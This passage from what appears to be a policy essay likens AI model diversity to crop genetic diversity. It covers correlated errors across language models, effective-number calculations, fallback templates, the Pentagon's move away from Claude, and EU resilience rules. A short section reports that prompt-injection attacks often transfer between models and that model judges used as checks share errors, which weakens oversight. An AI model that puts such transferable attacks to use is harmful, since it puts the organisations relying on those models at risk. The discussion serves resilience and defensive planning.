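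Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, which produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

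Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain.

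Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

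Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since models with little else in common can pick the same tempting wrong option. That matters to researchers studying the cause, but a fallback that repeats the main model's mistake doesn't help the user either way.

### How many models a group is worth

The effective number of varieties has a counterpart for models. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the group gives about as much evidence as

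n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

models whose errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, applied it to multiple-choice questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) to numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts by models from three companies. Their average correlation was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which gives an effective number of 1.2.

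| Group | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier judges (same study) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The six, plus five small open-weight judges (same study) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions (Nee and colleagues) | 7 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
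| Estimates, one answer per model (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |

Adding five open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) to the frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges. This figure measures the judges' independence, not their quality, so a judge that tossed a coin would count as fully independent. The five open-weight models were right 66% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 92%.

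Company names are a poor guide to which models fail independently. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Google models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer or basic design made models agree more on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points.

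Some pairs are much closer than that. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public link between them. An organisation that buys several AI products should therefore ask which base model each one uses. Products that share a base model may count as one, like wheat varieties that share a resistance gene. Overlap in training data is harder to check because companies rarely publish full details.

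Buyers can also compare models by their output. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together, since shared patterns take up less space, and corrected for how often each character appeared. The pairs that differed most by this measure shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs, after accounting for chance. Similarity in the responses' meaning predicted almost none of the overlap in wrong answers. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way produces a better fallback.

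### Attacks that carry over

An attack that makes one model misbehave can often work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested successful attacks from a public competition on other models and found that many still worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a later contest, warns that such contests may overstate how often attacks transfer, because participants can adapt what worked on one model for use on the next.

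*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks tuned to its internal workings typically do not. But unlike a fungus, an attacker can try an attack on every model in a group before using it. An organisation that relies on diversity for security should therefore test its models against the same attacks, and not assume that a new attack will have to overcome them one at a time.

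### Four templates

| Template | What to keep | Who would pay | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models in one organisation (variety mixture) | Two or three models in regular use | The organisation | Switch off the main model for a day |
| Different models for different agencies (regional deployment) | A limit on how many agencies depend on one model | Central government | Compare the models' errors on tasks the agencies share |
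| Stored models (gene bank) | Model files, the software to run them, and access to enough computers | Governments or groups of users | Start each model on a schedule and give it real work |
| Shared failure reports (rust surveillance) | A common database and a standard set of test tasks | Model companies and governments | Plant a harmless fault and time the warning |

The idea of combining models from different companies comes from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes it for building and testing software. Kim and colleagues discuss giving different employers different models, but they don't discuss a government plan for doing so. The stored-model template, the form of failure reporting described here, and the suggestions about payment and tests are inferences from the crop evidence.

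Most model errors, unlike rust spores, do not spread from one model to another. Using several models can therefore help an organisation only by limiting how much work a faulty model handles, or by letting the organisation compare the models' answers.

A simple vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In the tests by Nee and colleagues, the most popular answer among seven models was right 88.6% of the time, while the best model scored 95.3%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap, with 84.3% for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. Wheat mixtures can also do worse than their best variety. When Nee and colleagues gave more weight to models with a better record, accuracy rose to 96.2%, slightly above the best model.

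Another option is to use a second model as a check and send any disagreement to a person. Figures from Hossain and colleagues suggest that if two frontier judges each have an 8% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. The check would therefore catch only about 40% of errors. A small open-weight judge would catch about 55%, but would also raise false alarms on about 30% of all items.

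It therefore makes sense for an organisation to give most work to its best model and a small, fixed share to another, so that staff know how to use both. Denmark requires each variety in a wheat mixture to yield nearly as much as a standard mixture, and an organisation could similarly require the fallback to reach a minimum score on the organisation's own tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that users should remeasure the errors that models share whenever a company updates one of them.

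Assigning different models to different agencies may still leave many of the same people with the same wrong decision. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer picks a language model at random to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

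The template would work better against a legal order or a withdrawal, because agencies with other suppliers could carry on. Someone would need the power to enforce it. North American oat breeders did not keep to their voluntary zones for rust genes, and agencies left to themselves may likewise all choose the model they consider best. A central purchasing office could limit each model's share. It could also compensate agencies that receive a weaker model, since the whole government would benefit from the diversity.

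Stored AI models do not lose viability with age as seeds do, and copying them is cheap. However, users may be unable to run them when the need arises. ICARDA's backup seed survived in Svalbard, but staff needed years to multiply it. Users of a stored model could face a similar delay if they had to find computers, rebuild the software around it and learn how to use it. Whoever stores a model should therefore also keep the instructions, connections to other software and test results that users rely on, and arrange a contract for computing power.

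Users also need permission to run the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise does not let customers run them without Anthropic. An independent store of fallback models would have to hold open-weight models or negotiate licences in advance.

Older models may fail differently from new ones, though partly because they fail more often. They also stop receiving protection against new attacks, just as a landrace stored in a freezer stops adapting to new pathogen races. Stored models would therefore need security tests as well as checks that they still run. Few organisations would pay for this on their own, which is an argument for public funding, as with gene banks.

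**Shared failure reports.** Rust surveys work because laboratories use the same test varieties and publish which resistance genes have failed. A useful report of an AI failure would name the product's base model and version, so that users of other products built on that model could check theirs. Voluntary reports, like the leaves people send to the British rust survey, cannot show how common a fault is. To measure this, participating organisations could run the same test tasks on their models every day, as IPMorama did with its sentinel plots of wheat.

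The EU's AI Act already requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but those reports do not automatically reach other users. Publishing full details could help attackers, so the system would need to tell the model's maker and affected users first. It would also need to be fast, because a faulty model could do a great deal of work in the four months it took to get the Ug99 result from Nepal.

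### What switching costs, and who has to prepare

The Pentagon's experience shows that having other suppliers on the market is different from having a fallback ready. In March 2026 users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people would take much longer than removing the software. Air Force Times reported that some military users delayed the change because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok model often gave inconsistent answers.

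In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model.

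The removal therefore took a little over seven months, much less than the 18 months users had feared. But a system can lose Claude before it has an equally good replacement. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found one. None of these accounts gives the total cost. They also don't compare the old and new models on the same military tasks, so the size of the capability gap is unknown.

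The gap between 66% and 92% in the tests by Hossain and colleagues is probably larger than it would be for a well-chosen fallback, because their open-weight models were small and much larger ones exist. The result still shows why an organisation should measure the gap on its own work before an emergency. A fallback that can draft letters may be useless for analysing intelligence, and staff may need to do some tasks by hand.

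After the order against Anthropic, law firms advised government contractors to prepare. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* recommended a written transition plan and tests of the replacement models. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms in the EU to have exit plans for outside computer services that support critical or important functions. These services can include AI models. The firms must identify alternatives, plan how to move to them and test the plans.

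The act does not require a firm to keep the alternative running, or to show that it makes different mistakes. A bank could probably comply by naming a second product built on the same base model as the first. That might help if the first supplier went out of business, but it would give little protection against a flaw in the shared model.
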